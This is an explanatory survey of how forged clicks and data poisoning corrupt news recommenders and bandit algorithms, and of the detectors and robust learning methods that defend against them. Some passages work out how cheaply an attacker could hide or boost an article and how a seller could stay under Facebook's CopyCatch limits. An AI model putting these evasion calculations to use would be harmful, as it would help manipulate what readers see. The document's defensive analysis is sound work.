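Researchers have studied this problem mostly on data other than clicks. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing detectors of drift, meaning change in a data stream over time, can't tell real drift from forged drift, so an attacker can make a system adapt to a change that never happened or slow its response to a real one. Their detector learns a compressed description of the normal stream and reports drift when new data no longer fit it. They designed its training to reduce the influence of poisoned records, and tested it on classification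 data.

On a news site, the first kind of attack could work by deliberately setting off the detector. Suppose A has its usual 10,000 impressions at 4%, and the site discards an article's record after an alarm. Lowering A's rate to 2% would take 10,000 fake non-clicks, but an unbroken run of about 420 would set off the likelihood-ratio test and erase the record. UCB would soon show A again, but its new record would be short, so far fewer fakes would be needed to outweigh it. Investigating an alarm is safer than erasing the record automatically.

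Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for a malware classifier work differently against the drift detector that runs alongside it. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes a drift detector running on network traffic from connected devices while an attacker poisons the training data. A small fraction of the alarms coincided with the poisoning. According to the study, drift should not be read as proof of an attack.

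Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, compared the size of an attack with that of ordinary drift. For Amazon products with at least 300 reviews, they measured how far the ratings in later blocks of 30 reviews had moved from those in each product's first 120. This distance is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to shift for the two distributions to match, minus the shift that chance would produce.

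Replacing six of a block's 30 ratings with five stars increased this measure by 0.076 on average, and only 64% of the altered blocks moved further from the reference. Unaltered blocks were already 0.104 away. Their reviews were unlabelled, so some may have been fake, but Guo and colleagues attribute the distance mainly to ordinary change over time. They isolated the attack's effect by comparing each altered block with an unaltered copy, which an operator wouldn't have.

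Detection is easier if the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that detects tampering with few false alarms, even when the attacker starts late or attacks only some of the time. The guarantee requires this "information advantage". In the paper, an attacker intercepts a learning agent's signals, but a news site could look for its own advantage in data other than clicks.

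### Side effects and other kinds of feedback

An attack aimed at one group of readers may change what many others see, as the Yahoo test showed. After each update, an operator could run the old and new models on the same sample of recent visits and count how often the recommended article changed. If most of the changes favour one article, someone should look at it. Breaking news produces the same pattern, so an editor who knows the day's events could judge the alert better than software.

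Reading time gives the operator a second signal for each click. Suppose that half of genuine clicks lead to at least 30 seconds of reading and that no fake clicks do. If fakes made up half of B's clicks, the share that led to reading would fall to about 25%. Without fakes, 12 or fewer clicks out of 50 would lead to reading in only about one sample in 6,500. The operator can therefore notice a problem after about 50 clicks, whereas a test on click rates needs thousands of impressions.

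A misleading headline has the same effect, because readers leave when the article isn't what they expected. An attacker can forge reading times too, but to avoid detection the fakes would have to match the whole distribution of honest ones, not just their average. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues changed six ratings without changing a block's average, and measures that compared the whole distribution still detected the change. This is impossible with clicks alone, because when every reward is 0 or 1, the average determines the whole distribution.

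Subscriptions are harder to forge than clicks because they cost money, but they are also much rarer. If one article view in 2,000 led to a subscription, the operator would need 100,000 views to collect 50. Subscriptions are therefore better for a weekly check on a section or an author than for choosing one evening's headlines.

### Random traffic and trusted readers

Some sites already show a randomly chosen article on a share of visits. MSN did this a third of the time. On those visits, every article appears in the same slot, at the same hours and to the same mix of readers. The operator can compare article A's click rate with the average for all articles shown this way, which cancels out anything that raises or lowers every rate together. These visits also keep supplying data on articles the model has stopped favouring.

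Forged clicks can't change which articles appear in the randomized slice of traffic, but they can change the click rates recorded there. Fake visits are as likely as real ones to be assigned to the slice, and a program that clicks on article B whenever it appears will do so there too. Randomization removes the effects of position and of the model's own choices, but it doesn't remove forged clicks, so the slice isn't a reliable reference for detecting them.

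A clean reference needs rewards that the attacker can't alter. Rangi and colleagues study a learner that can verify some of its rewards through a secure channel or an audit. They prove that verifying on the order of log T rewards is enough to restore regret of order log T, however much the attacker changes the rest. They also prove that no algorithm with such low regret can recover with fewer than order log T verified rewards.

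The nearest equivalent on a news site would be clicks from readers the operator has good reason to trust, such as long-standing subscribers. Measuring B's 2% click rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 impressions. Suppose 1% of visits come from trusted readers and the site shows them random articles from a pool of 20. At 1,000 requests a second, MSN would collect 750 impressions of B in 25 minutes, while Complex would need about six weeks. A small site would have to count far more of its readers as trusted, on less evidence.

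Trusted readers also have different tastes from other visitors. If subscribers click on a political story twice as often as other visitors do, they may just care more about politics. The operator can allow for this by comparing the gap in click rates with the gap for similar articles. An article that is popular only with unknown visitors deserves a closer look if its subject usually appeals to both groups. To choose the trusted group, the operator needs information about readers' accounts and visits, which the rewards don't record.

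## Detection from accounts and traffic

Records of accounts and visits can help detect fake clicks as well as identify trusted readers. The 42 fake clicks that bring article B level with A are too few for tests on the rewards to detect, but the operator has good reason to investigate if they come from 42 accounts created on the same morning. Researchers have built detectors that use such records for bandits, and staff at Facebook and Alibaba have described ones for their own sites.

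### Comparing each reader with similar readers

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, added a detector to a contextual bandit for a setting where a few readers falsify some of their feedback and otherwise behave like everyone else. The first author's thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, 2025), traces the idea to collaborators at Adobe Research who were working on bot detection, and still calls the online detection of malicious users an open research area.

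The algorithm starts by linking every reader to every other reader. On each visit it then takes four steps:

1. It treats all readers still linked to the visitor, directly or through others, as one group, and estimates a single set of weights for the group's tastes. This estimate is robust, meaning that uncertain records count for less.
2. It picks an article using these weights and an uncertainty bonus, much as LinUCB does, and records the reward.
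3. It updates a robust estimate for the visitor alone, and cuts the visitor's link to any reader whose own robust estimate is now too different.
4. It updates a plain estimate for the visitor, in which every record counts fully. It then flags any reader whose plain estimate is too far from their group's robust one.

False rewards distort a forger's plain estimate much more than the group's estimate, which draws on many honest readers. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the algorithm has sorted readers into the right groups, anyone it flags is a forger with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ is a small number the operator chooses. An honest reader's plain estimate stays within one margin of error of their true tastes, and the group's estimate stays within another, so the two can't differ by more than the sum of those margins. The theorem limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the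 algorithm will flag any particular forger.

The margins are in fact so wide that the rule would miss almost everyone. For a reader with n records, the first margin is

[√(d ln(1 + n/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ] / √(e + λ)

where d is the number of features, λ is the constant that holds the weights near zero, and e measures how much the records reveal about the feature they cover least. Because e can be at most n/d, 1,000 records with 50 features, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05 give a margin of at least 2.96. The weights have length 1 at most, so the true tastes of two readers can't be more than 2 apart. A reader who reversed every single reward would usually escape.

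An operator could ignore the proven threshold and rank readers by the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues report results as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen forger above a randomly chosen honest reader, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Data | Readers | Share who forge | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 |
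| MovieLens films | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Amazon products | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.84 |
| Yelp restaurants | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 |

A simpler detector that used only robust estimates scored close to 0.5 on all four, so the contrast between a plain and a robust estimate matters.

The researchers simulated the forgery in these tests by reversing the forgers' rewards in the first 20,000 of 1,000,000 rounds. With 1,000 readers arriving at random, each forger falsified about 20 records out of 1,000. Amazon's and Yelp's data include signs of which users were dishonest, but the researchers used these only to choose whose rewards to reverse. The AUC therefore doesn't show whether the method would recognise those users from their real reviews. It also doesn't cover an account that behaves honestly for months and then starts to forge, or one that promotes a single article and otherwise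 clicks honestly.

The detector also needs long histories. In the synthetic test, the AUC was only 0.6 when each reader had made about 200 visits. Someone who opens a news site once a day would take almost three years to make 1,000 visits, while an attacker's account may need to forge clicks only once. The theory assumes that everyone in a group has exactly the same tastes. Tastes vary within real groups, so an honest reader with unusual interests can look like a forger.

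### What an AUC of 0.85 means when forgers are rare

The practical value of an AUC of 0.85 depends on how many readers are forgers. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 readers are forgers, and the scores of forgers and honest readers follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUC of 0.85 then puts the average forger 1.47 standard deviations above the average honest reader. If the operator accepts false alarms for 1% of honest readers, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, and only 19.5% of forgers score above it. The operator would flag 195 forgers and 990 honest readers.

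| False alarm rate | Forgers flagged (of 1,000) | Honest readers flagged (of 99,000) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 573 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 1% | 195 | 990 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 52 | 99 | 34% |

When honest readers outnumber forgers 99 to 1 and the false alarm rate is 1%, the detector catches about a fifth of the forgers, and about one flag in six is correct. With Yelp's AUC of 0.628, it would catch about 3% of the forgers, and one flag in 33 would be correct. Even if a detector caught every forger, only half its flags would be correct, because forgers are so rare. In the synthetic test, where 10% of readers were forgers, a detector that catches a fifth of them would be correct in about two flags out of three. Test results therefore look better than what an operator would see on a site with few forgers.

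The operator's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Suspending accounts would punish five honest readers for each forger. Leaving the flagged readers' clicks out of the training data is much milder. If all forgers click equally often, this removes a fifth of the forged clicks, and the attacker has to send about a quarter more to get the same effect. The 1% of honest clicks lost would come mostly from people whose tastes differ from their group's, and the recommender would stop learning about them. Losing a random 1% would hardly matter.

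### Accounts that act together

Many honest readers behave oddly, but twenty of them rarely do so in the same way at the same time. Detectors that look for groups can therefore be more reliable than those that judge each account alone. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a group detector that Facebook was then using against fake Likes of its Pages, the profiles organisations use to reach their fans.

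CopyCatch flags groups of accounts for lockstep behaviour, in which at least n accounts have all Liked the same m Pages and the Likes for each Page arrived within one window of a set length. The windows for different Pages can be weeks apart. In practice, an account needs to match only most of the Pages.

CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes, because checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take far too long. For each starting point, it moves the time windows to take in more accounts, then swaps Pages to take in more of those accounts' Likes, and repeats both steps until little changes.

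Beutel and colleagues work out how much this restricts someone who sells Likes and fills the orders one Page at a time. With N accounts and M Pages to promote, the seller can quickly deliver at most

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

CopyCatch, Facebook's system for detecting fake Likes, looks for groups of accounts that Like the same Pages at around the same times. In the paper's example, a group is at least 20 accounts that Like the same five Pages, with the Likes on each Page falling within a week. Facebook keeps the real values secret. A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could deliver 100,000 Likes without these limits. Under them, all 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages, but only 19 can Like each of the other 96, which makes 5,824 Likes in total. After that, a Page can gain only about three more a day. The calculation assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that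 meets the definition, and it doesn't cover sellers who plan their Likes more cleverly. The most they could deliver depends on a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that remains unsolved in general.

The evidence from the live system is unusually direct. In February 2013, Facebook's staff picked 22 of the detected groups at random and investigated each by hand. All 22 had used deceit:

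| Source of the Likes | Groups |
|---|---|
| Malicious browser extensions | 13 |
| Fake accounts | 5 |
| Stolen login details | 2 |
| Malware in the operating system | 1 |
| Tricking users into Liking a Page | 1 |

Even with a perfect score on 22 groups, up to about one group in eight could be innocent at the 95% confidence level, but the result is still far better than one flag in six. The table also shows that most of the groups consisted of real people whose browsers or accounts someone else controlled, so a check of whether an account belongs to a genuine person would have passed them. Facebook removed part of the flagged users' Likes from the past month and blocked them from Liking Pages for the next month, so the victims lost some of their own Likes too.

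It is much less clear how many groups CopyCatch missed. Beutel and colleagues ran it 20 times on the same data from new random starting points, and after the eleventh run only 13% of the accounts it caught were new on average. They conclude that it had found most of the attacks in the data, but the result covers only groups that fit CopyCatch's definition of an attack. They also planted 20 attacks in artificial data. One run found nearly all of the larger ones and flagged no innocent accounts, but it had trouble with groups that only just met the definition's limits.

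A news site couldn't use these rules unchanged. Facebook users choose among millions of Pages, so two strangers rarely Like the same five in the same week, but thousands of strangers click on a news site's five lead stories in a single morning. The operator would have to look for shared clicks on unpopular stories, or compare a group's clicks with what each reader's home page showed. An attack on a single article can also escape this kind of check, because 42 accounts that promote only article B have just one suspicious click in common.

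Such a detector would also be too slow to flag a group before the model had learned from its clicks. Facebook took about 45 minutes to prepare a 100-gigabyte dataset before the search began, whereas MSN's learner gets each record about 10 minutes after the choice. The operator would need to remove those clicks and retrain the model, which is possible with the Decision Service because it stores the order of events.

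### Fake clicks on Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, use fake clicks to tie a poor product to popular ones. Groups of accounts click on both, so the recommender predicts that people who like the popular product will want the poor one too. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, call this the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack and report techniques that find it quickly in real shopping data. The attack resembles the fake co-visits that Yang, Gong and Cai used to change YouTube's lists of related videos.

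Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, trained a neural network to find these clicks. Their Taobao dataset links about a million customers to 380,000 products through 3.1 million clicks. The network combines three kinds of information:

- what the site knows about each customer and product
- how busy the surrounding part of the click network is, for example whether a click connects a customer with at least two products to a product with at least five customers
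- which community of similar customers each person belongs to

The detector learns from clicks that the company has labelled as fake or genuine. On labelled clicks held back for testing, it found 98% of the fakes, and 93% of the clicks it flagged were fake. On a second, public dataset, the figures were 88% and 62%.

A simple rule that counted every click in the busy part of the network as fake also did well on the Taobao data. With the best setting for "busy", it found 78% of the fakes and was right 84% of the time. Without communities, the network found almost the same share of fakes, and its precision fell by less than two percentage points.

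The base-rate problem applies here too. About 15% of the labelled Taobao clicks are fake, and the published figures imply that the network wrongly flagged 1.4% of the genuine ones. If 1% of clicks were fake, only about 42% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

The labels are a larger concern, because 96% of the clicks in the Taobao data are unlabelled. Yu and colleagues explain that business experts labelled some clicks by hand and judged others with the help of a filter that picks out dense groups. In the second case, clicks were marked as attacks even when the experts weren't fully convinced. The company also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under its own rules, which gave it some examples it could be sure of. A click counts as genuine if the customer or the product has no other clicks in the data, and this includes forged clicks from accounts used only once.

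A detector that learns from labels has trouble with attacks that nobody recognised when the labels were made. *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* (Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues) criticises most earlier methods for this. Small attacks are especially hard to learn to detect. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues) points out that when attackers use few fake profiles and imitate normal behaviour, the detector has few examples to learn from, and many honest users resemble the fake ones by chance. Article B needs only a few dozen clicks, so an attack on a small news site would often be of this kind.

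### Limiting the seller instead of the click

A platform can also act against whoever benefits from the fake clicks. *Fraud Regulating Policy for E-Commerce via Constrained Contextual Bandits* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alibaba tested this. Its fraud detectors list sellers suspected of buying fake visits or purchases. Removing these sellers would also lose their real sales, and some are listed by mistake. Alibaba had been lowering their ranking scores by hand, but the effect was unpredictable. Even a large penalty changed nothing when few other sellers offered the product, while a small one removed the seller completely when many did.

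Hu and colleagues use a contextual bandit to decide, for each search, whether to block all of the listed sellers or none of them before ranking. The bandit uses 74 facts about the buyer and the search, and is set up to show as many honest sellers as possible while keeping total sales within 5% of their usual level. On 300,000 logged searches, it cut the listed sellers' share of impressions from 33% to 12% and reduced sales by about 5%. A live test on a small part of the site's traffic gave similar results.

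News sites could treat publishers or authors in the same way, but the list of offenders takes several days to update and most stories are over by then, so the method suits repeat offenders better than single stories. If a site penalizes whoever gains from fake clicks, an attacker could also send obvious fakes to a rival's article to get the rival onto the list. Demoting a rival is normally the harder attack, and a careless penalty could make it much easier.

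### Invalid clicks in advertising

Online advertising has the most developed rules for false clicks because advertisers pay for clicks. PPC Land's *X iOS update disables JavaScript during link prefetch generating artificial traffic* (2025) summarises these rules. The Media Rating Council, which sets standards for audience measurement in the United States, defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality criteria or doesn't represent legitimate traffic. Google's documentation lists types of invalid traffic that counters should routinely remove, including known bots and crawlers, programs that don't identify themselves as a web browser, and pages that software loads before anyone asks for them.

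These checks compare a visit with lists and with what the visitor's software reports about itself. They suit crawlers that identify themselves, but they can't detect a program that runs inside an ordinary browser on a home computer, as the malicious extensions on Facebook did. A news site can and probably should use the same lists, but no outside customer pays for the clicks inside its recommender or asks for an audit of them.

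Estimates of how much traffic escapes the lists vary widely. PPC Land cites a report by Pixalate, an ad-fraud detection company, that put invalid traffic at 18% of TikTok's mobile app traffic in May 2024, up from 13% a month earlier. CHEQ, a cybersecurity firm, estimated that 75.85% of visits from X to its advertising clients' websites around the 2024 Super Bowl were fake, according to Search Engine Land's *X's surge in traffic for advertisers is fake, report claims*. The two estimates cover different platforms and customers, and both companies sell protection against the problem they measure. A news site can't use these figures to determine how many of its own clicks are forged.

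### What removal counts can show

Social networks publish counts of the fake accounts and fake engagement they remove. These counts can show the minimum size of an attack, but they leave out whatever the platform didn't find. After Romania's 2024 election, for example, TikTok's later count of fake accounts was much larger than its first.

Platforms publish how many forged clicks they remove, but not how many were made or what share they caught. One million removed clicks could be about 90% of 1.1 million forgeries or 20% of 5 million. If the count doubles in the next report, attackers may have forged twice as many clicks, or the platform may have improved its filter. Beutel and colleagues show that the number of users CopyCatch caught fell over three months and take it as a sign that there were fewer attacks, but the number would also fall if sellers had learned to avoid the detector.

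An operator with two detectors can roughly estimate how many forgers both miss. Suppose one flags 1,000 forgers, the other flags 800, and 400 are on both lists. The second detector found 40% of the forgers the first one flagged. If it finds 40% of all forgers, there must be 2,000, and 600 have escaped both. This works only if all the flags are right and the two detectors miss forgers independently. In practice, both are likely to miss the most careful ones, so the true number would be higher.

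### False clicks without a forger

Some false clicks involve no attacker. In early November 2025, X, formerly Twitter, changed its iPhone app to load linked pages in the background before the user tapped on them, as Roth reported for The Verge in *X appears to be sending fake traffic across the web*. Other websites recorded these loads as visits. *X is opening any tweet link in a webview*, a post by the online shop owner stillatit, describes traffic that doubled or tripled overnight. Paul Frazee, chief technology officer of the rival network Bluesky, told users that the change had ruined Bluesky's count of daily visitors who weren't logged in.

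Chris Best, chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack, celebrated the surge on 3 November but wrote a day later that most of it was fake. According to PPC Land, Substack then estimated its real views from other measures that preloaded pages didn't trigger. For example, if one genuine view in 50 leads to a Like, a site with 100,000 recorded views and 500 Likes had about 25,000 genuine views. Best concluded that real traffic from X had still risen about fourfold from a low level. The estimate depends on the ratio staying the same. If the new links also brought in more casual readers, who Like fewer posts, it would undercount real views.

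X said that a fix went out on 8 November. The episode lasted only days, but it shows how a recommender could go wrong without any attack. Some article pages contain a panel of recommended stories. If the site's server logs an impression whenever it sends such a page, each preloaded page adds an impression that nobody saw or could click. Ten thousand of these with article A in the panel would halve A's recorded click rate, just as 10,000 fake non-clicks would. The ranking would barely change if preloading affected all articles equally, but traffic from a social network tends to arrive at a few popular pages, so the recorded click rates of the stories in those pages' panels would fall most.

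On a site that ranks stories by counting visits, the same error would have the opposite effect and push the preloaded story up. A site can avoid both problems by recording an impression only when the article appears on the reader's screen, as Personalizer's option for inactive decisions allowed.

### AI agents that browse for people

AI agents are harder to classify. Some companies now offer programs that use a language model to operate a real web browser and do tasks for people, such as booking a flight. If someone asks an agent to summarize the day's news and it opens six stories, the clicks result from a real person's request, but that person never saw the headlines. Most of these clicks would count as forged feedback even though nobody meant to deceive.

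The effect on a recommender depends on which articles the agents open. If agents make 1% of visits and open whatever the site shows them, article A's recorded click rate rises from 4% to about 5% and B's from 2% to about 3%, so A stays ahead. If agents make 2% of visits, and always open B and never A because their model favors B's subject, the two articles draw level at just over 3.9%. This is the same share of visits that malware would need in the earlier example.

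Researchers began to measure in 2026 how well websites can tell agents from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) tested seven agents and a group of human users on a purpose-built website, where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Browser details such as version and settings helped little because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished agents from people and from one another. A detector based on these signals recognised all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, whose network protects many websites, recognised one.

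*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of an agent's requests, how it sets up encrypted connections and its behaviour on the page to identify the agent as well as detect it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies agents from what they do in the interface. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) collected AI tools' fingerprints by having them visit test websites.

A news site would have less behavior to analyze than these experiments did, because booking a flight involves typing names and dates, while a visit to a front page may consist of one scroll and one click. Aftenposten's researchers, Holzleitner and colleagues, used a cruder signal when they cleaned the data from their test, removing subscribers who often spent very little time on the articles they had clicked on. That rule would catch an agent that opens a page, copies the text and leaves, but also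 a person who skims headlines. A test with seven agents also can't establish how many of a site's human readers its detector would flag by mistake, and when agent traffic is low, whether the detector is usable depends on that number. Agents change with every update, so a fingerprint may stop working.

Because many agent visits are legitimate, the operator can let suspected agents read the page and either keep their clicks out of the training data or train a separate model on those clicks.

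### Which forged clicks the filters catch

The best public evidence that a running filter catches forged feedback is still CopyCatch, which found accounts that acted in sync across many Pages. Taobao's detector was highly accurate on attacks the company already knew how to recognise, but Yu and colleagues tested it on stored data. Advertising standards call for routine removal of crawlers and preloaded pages, but that doesn't show that every site removes them. Substack initially counted preloaded views and later corrected the total. The one deployed product in the 2026 test mostly failed against AI agents.

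None of this evidence comes from a news recommender or covers a small campaign for a single story. Suppose 42 real people, or 42 infected browsers, each click once on article B. A list-based filter would let these clicks through because they come from ordinary browsers. A lockstep detector with Facebook's example limits requires five shared targets, and these visitors share only one. The method of Wang, Yu and colleagues needs hundreds of records per reader, and one false click hardly changes an estimate with 50 features. Mouse movements would help only if software made the clicks. A site might still catch these visitors through signals that it keeps secret, such as shared addresses or newly opened accounts, but no published figure shows how often that happens.

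An operator could measure its filter's catch rate by hiring people and running automated browsers to click on chosen stories through the ordinary website. It would keep a list of those clicks and remove them before the model learned from them. If the filter stopped 240 out of 300, its catch rate for that type of attack would be 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Taobao could have measured this with its hired attackers, but Yu and colleagues describe them only as a source of labels.

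## Learning that tolerates forged clicks

When a site's filters miss a forged click, the recommender learns from it. Since 2018 theorists have designed bandit algorithms that limit the damage from forged feedback without having to detect it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the standard version of the problem. One of its examples is click fraud in advertising, where a bot repeatedly triggers a rival's ad and never clicks on it.

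These methods assume that most clicks are honest and measure an attack by its corruption level C, the sum of all changes to rewards over the run. C can be much smaller than the number of forged visits. A fake click adds almost 1 to C, because an honest reader would rarely have clicked. A fake non-click on article A adds only about 0.04 on average, so the 10,000 fake non-clicks that bring A level with B give a C of about 400.

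### Widening the margin of error

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a relative of UCB that shows all the articles in turn and permanently drops any whose click rate falls too far below the leader's. A few forged clicks at the start can make it drop the best article. If C is known, the remedy is to use a wider margin of error for each article's click rate:

√(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

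Here K is the number of articles, T the number of impressions in the run, n the number of impressions the article has had so far and δ the accepted chance of failure. The first part allows for random variation, as in UCB, and the second allows for forgery, since changes that total C can't move an average over n impressions by more than C/n.

The second part, C/n, shrinks slowly on a news site. If the operator allows for 3,000 forged clicks, each article needs 300,000 impressions before C/n falls to one percentage point, half the gap between A and B. A pool of 20 articles would need 6 million impressions, even if nobody forged any clicks.

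To avoid that, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the algorithm. The fast copy makes no allowance for forgery. The slow copy handles a randomly chosen 1/C of impressions, so about one unit of corruption reaches it on average. When the slow copy drops an article, the fast copy must drop it too. If C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, each handling half as many impressions as the one before, and each copy also drops any article that a slower copy has dropped.

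With 10 million impressions and C at 3,000, the slow copy would get about 3,300 impressions, or 167 for each of 20 articles. That would yield about seven clicks on A and three on B, too few to tell the two articles apart.

Some loss is unavoidable. If an attacker erases half of A's clicks at random, A and B look the same, and the site shows them equally often. After 5,000 impressions of each, the attacker has erased 100 clicks, and the site has lost about 100 by showing B instead of A. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of only order log T on honest data can be made to lose an amount proportional to C.

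### Giving weak articles another chance

The bound for the many-copy algorithm multiplies C by at least K/Δ, where K is the number of articles and Δ is the gap in click rate between the best article and a rival. With 20 articles and a gap of two percentage points, K/Δ is 1,000. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse", an algorithm that reduces the multiplier to K.

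BARBAR divides the run into epochs, each up to four times as long as the last. Within an epoch it picks articles at random with fixed probabilities, favouring those that did well in the previous epoch. It never drops an article, so a good one that looked bad can recover. It estimates click rates from the previous epoch alone, so old forgeries don't distort the estimates indefinitely.

The guarantee needs far more traffic than a news story gets. With 20 articles, 10 million impressions and δ at 0.05, the constants in the proof require about 11,500 impressions per article in the first epoch, 46,000 in the second and 184,000 in the third. BARBAR can't separate click rates two percentage points apart until the seventh epoch, after more than 300 million impressions. Over 10 million impressions, it would show all 20 articles equally often. An operator could choose smaller constants, but the proof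 would no longer apply.

### Attackers who act before or after the choice

Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. both assume that the attacker fixes the false rewards in each round before the algorithm picks an article. The attacker may know each article's probability of being picked, but not which one will be. In the attacks by Jun et al., the attacker sees the pick before setting the false reward.

BARBAR's first epoch shows how much this matters. It spreads 230,000 impressions at random over 20 articles. With C = 1,000, an attacker who must commit in advance can set article B's reward to a click in 1,000 chosen rounds. B appears in about 50 of them, so its recorded click rate rises by less than half a percentage point. If the attacker can wait for B to appear, all 1,000 false clicks are recorded for B and raise its rate by almost nine points.

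The two models also count the same attack differently. Suppose an automated account on a site with MSN's settings always clicks on B when B appears, which is on 1.65% of visits. If the attacker commits before the pick, every visit adds up to 1 to C, whether or not B appears. If the attacker acts after the pick, only the visits with a false click add to C, about one in 61. The first count suits an outsider, who is limited by the number of visits they can fake, while the second suits an insider who edits the log, because it includes only the records they change.

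According to Rangi and colleagues, an attacker who commits before the pick needs a C proportional to T to make BARBAR's losses grow in proportion to T. If the attacker acts after the pick and C is unknown, the guarantees they describe hold only up to a C of about √T.

### Trusting uncertain records less

For contextual bandits, the main result comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, who let the attacker act after the pick. Their algorithm works like LinUCB but gives each record a weight:

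w = min(1, α / √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x))

The square root is LinUCB's measure of uncertainty about this kind of reader and article, and α is a threshold that the operator sets. The matrix V and the vector b are sums of weighted records. A click on a familiar combination of reader and article counts fully, while a click on one with hardly any history counts much less.

Without weights, a single false click on a rare combination can shift the estimates a great deal, and the possible error grows with C. With them, each false click adds at most α to the error, measured on the scale of the uncertainty bonus, so all of them together add at most αC. He and colleagues make α inversely proportional to C, which keeps αC at a constant size. The resulting regret is roughly

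d√T + dC

where d is the number of weights the model learns. The first term is the price of learning from honest clicks, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The second is the price of the forgeries. Earlier methods had a term of dC√T instead, so even a few forged clicks could ruin the guarantee. He and colleagues cite a proof that the dC term can't be improved either.

On a site with 20 articles and no information about readers, d is 20. Over 10 million impressions, √T is about 3,160. If readers click on the best article 4% of the time, the site could collect at most 400,000 clicks. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which would make the bounds larger.

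| Corruption level C | Bound on lost clicks | Share of all possible clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,000 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 83,000 | 21% |
| 3,160 | 126,000 | 32% |
| 16,800 | 400,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2.1 million | 516% |

The last row describes a site where 1% of impressions carry a forged click. The bound on lost clicks is then five times the number of clicks the site could have had, so it guarantees nothing. But the bound covers the worst case, and a real attack may do much less harm.

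Operators seldom know C, so He and colleagues guess a limit for it. The bound holds with the guess in place of C if the true C is below the guess, but there is no useful guarantee if the true C is above it. They suggest √T, which is about 3,160 forged clicks in this example, or 0.03% of impressions. A higher limit means more regret even when nobody attacks. They also prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because an algorithm with regret R on honest data can be forced into losses proportional to T once C reaches about R/d.

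A limit of 3,160 does cover the attacks that need the fewest changes. Under UCB with the tighter bonus, an insider could hide A for 10 million impressions by erasing 32 clicks. Adding 15,000 fake non-clicks on A would do the same, with a C of about 600. Keeping B in the slot for as long would take more than 200,000 fake clicks, far above the limit. But the harm from boosting B grows only in proportion to the attacker's effort, even under ordinary UCB. Robust algorithms are therefore most useful against attackers who try to hide a good article.

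The weights also slow learning. With a limit of 3,160 and the settings recommended by He and colleagues, an article's first 10,000 impressions would together count as about 23 ordinary ones, and new records wouldn't get full weight until the article had about 2.7 million impressions. An operator using these weights would have to choose a much larger α by experiment, as Li and colleagues did with LinUCB's bonus.

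Later work extends these methods to other settings. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* covers ranked lists in which each visit brings at most one click. Wang and colleagues' detector compares each reader with similar readers, but their weights depend on each reader's own history, so a new account's first clicks count for little. This would hamper an attacker with many fresh accounts, but the site would also learn more slowly from honest newcomers.

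### Checking a limited number of rewards

Operators can avoid the dependence on C if they can verify some rewards. The simplest scheme from Rangi and colleagues verifies every reward until one article is clearly the best, then shows that article for the rest of the run. Forged clicks have no effect during verification because the algorithm uses only verified rewards, and none afterwards because it has stopped learning.

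The number of checks grows with log T and with 1/Δ². With a two-point gap (Δ = 0.02) and 10 million impressions (T), ln T / Δ² is about 40,000 for each rival, or 770,000 for 19 rivals. A test designed for clicks, which vary much less than the general proof allows, would need about 2,500 checks per rival. The scheme also assumes that the best article stays the best, but on a news site a new story may overtake it within the hour. Rangi and colleagues propose a version of UCB that continues verified exploration throughout the run.

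For operators who can make only M checks, Rangi and colleagues modify BARBAR. The modified algorithm calculates an article's click rate from all its records, but keeps the result within a set margin of the rate among verified ones. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of articles, the regret from forgery is at most the smaller of C and T/√M. If C is 100,000 and T is 10 million impressions, the first 10,000 checks don't improve the bound, and 100,000 checks reduce it to about 32,000 lost clicks.

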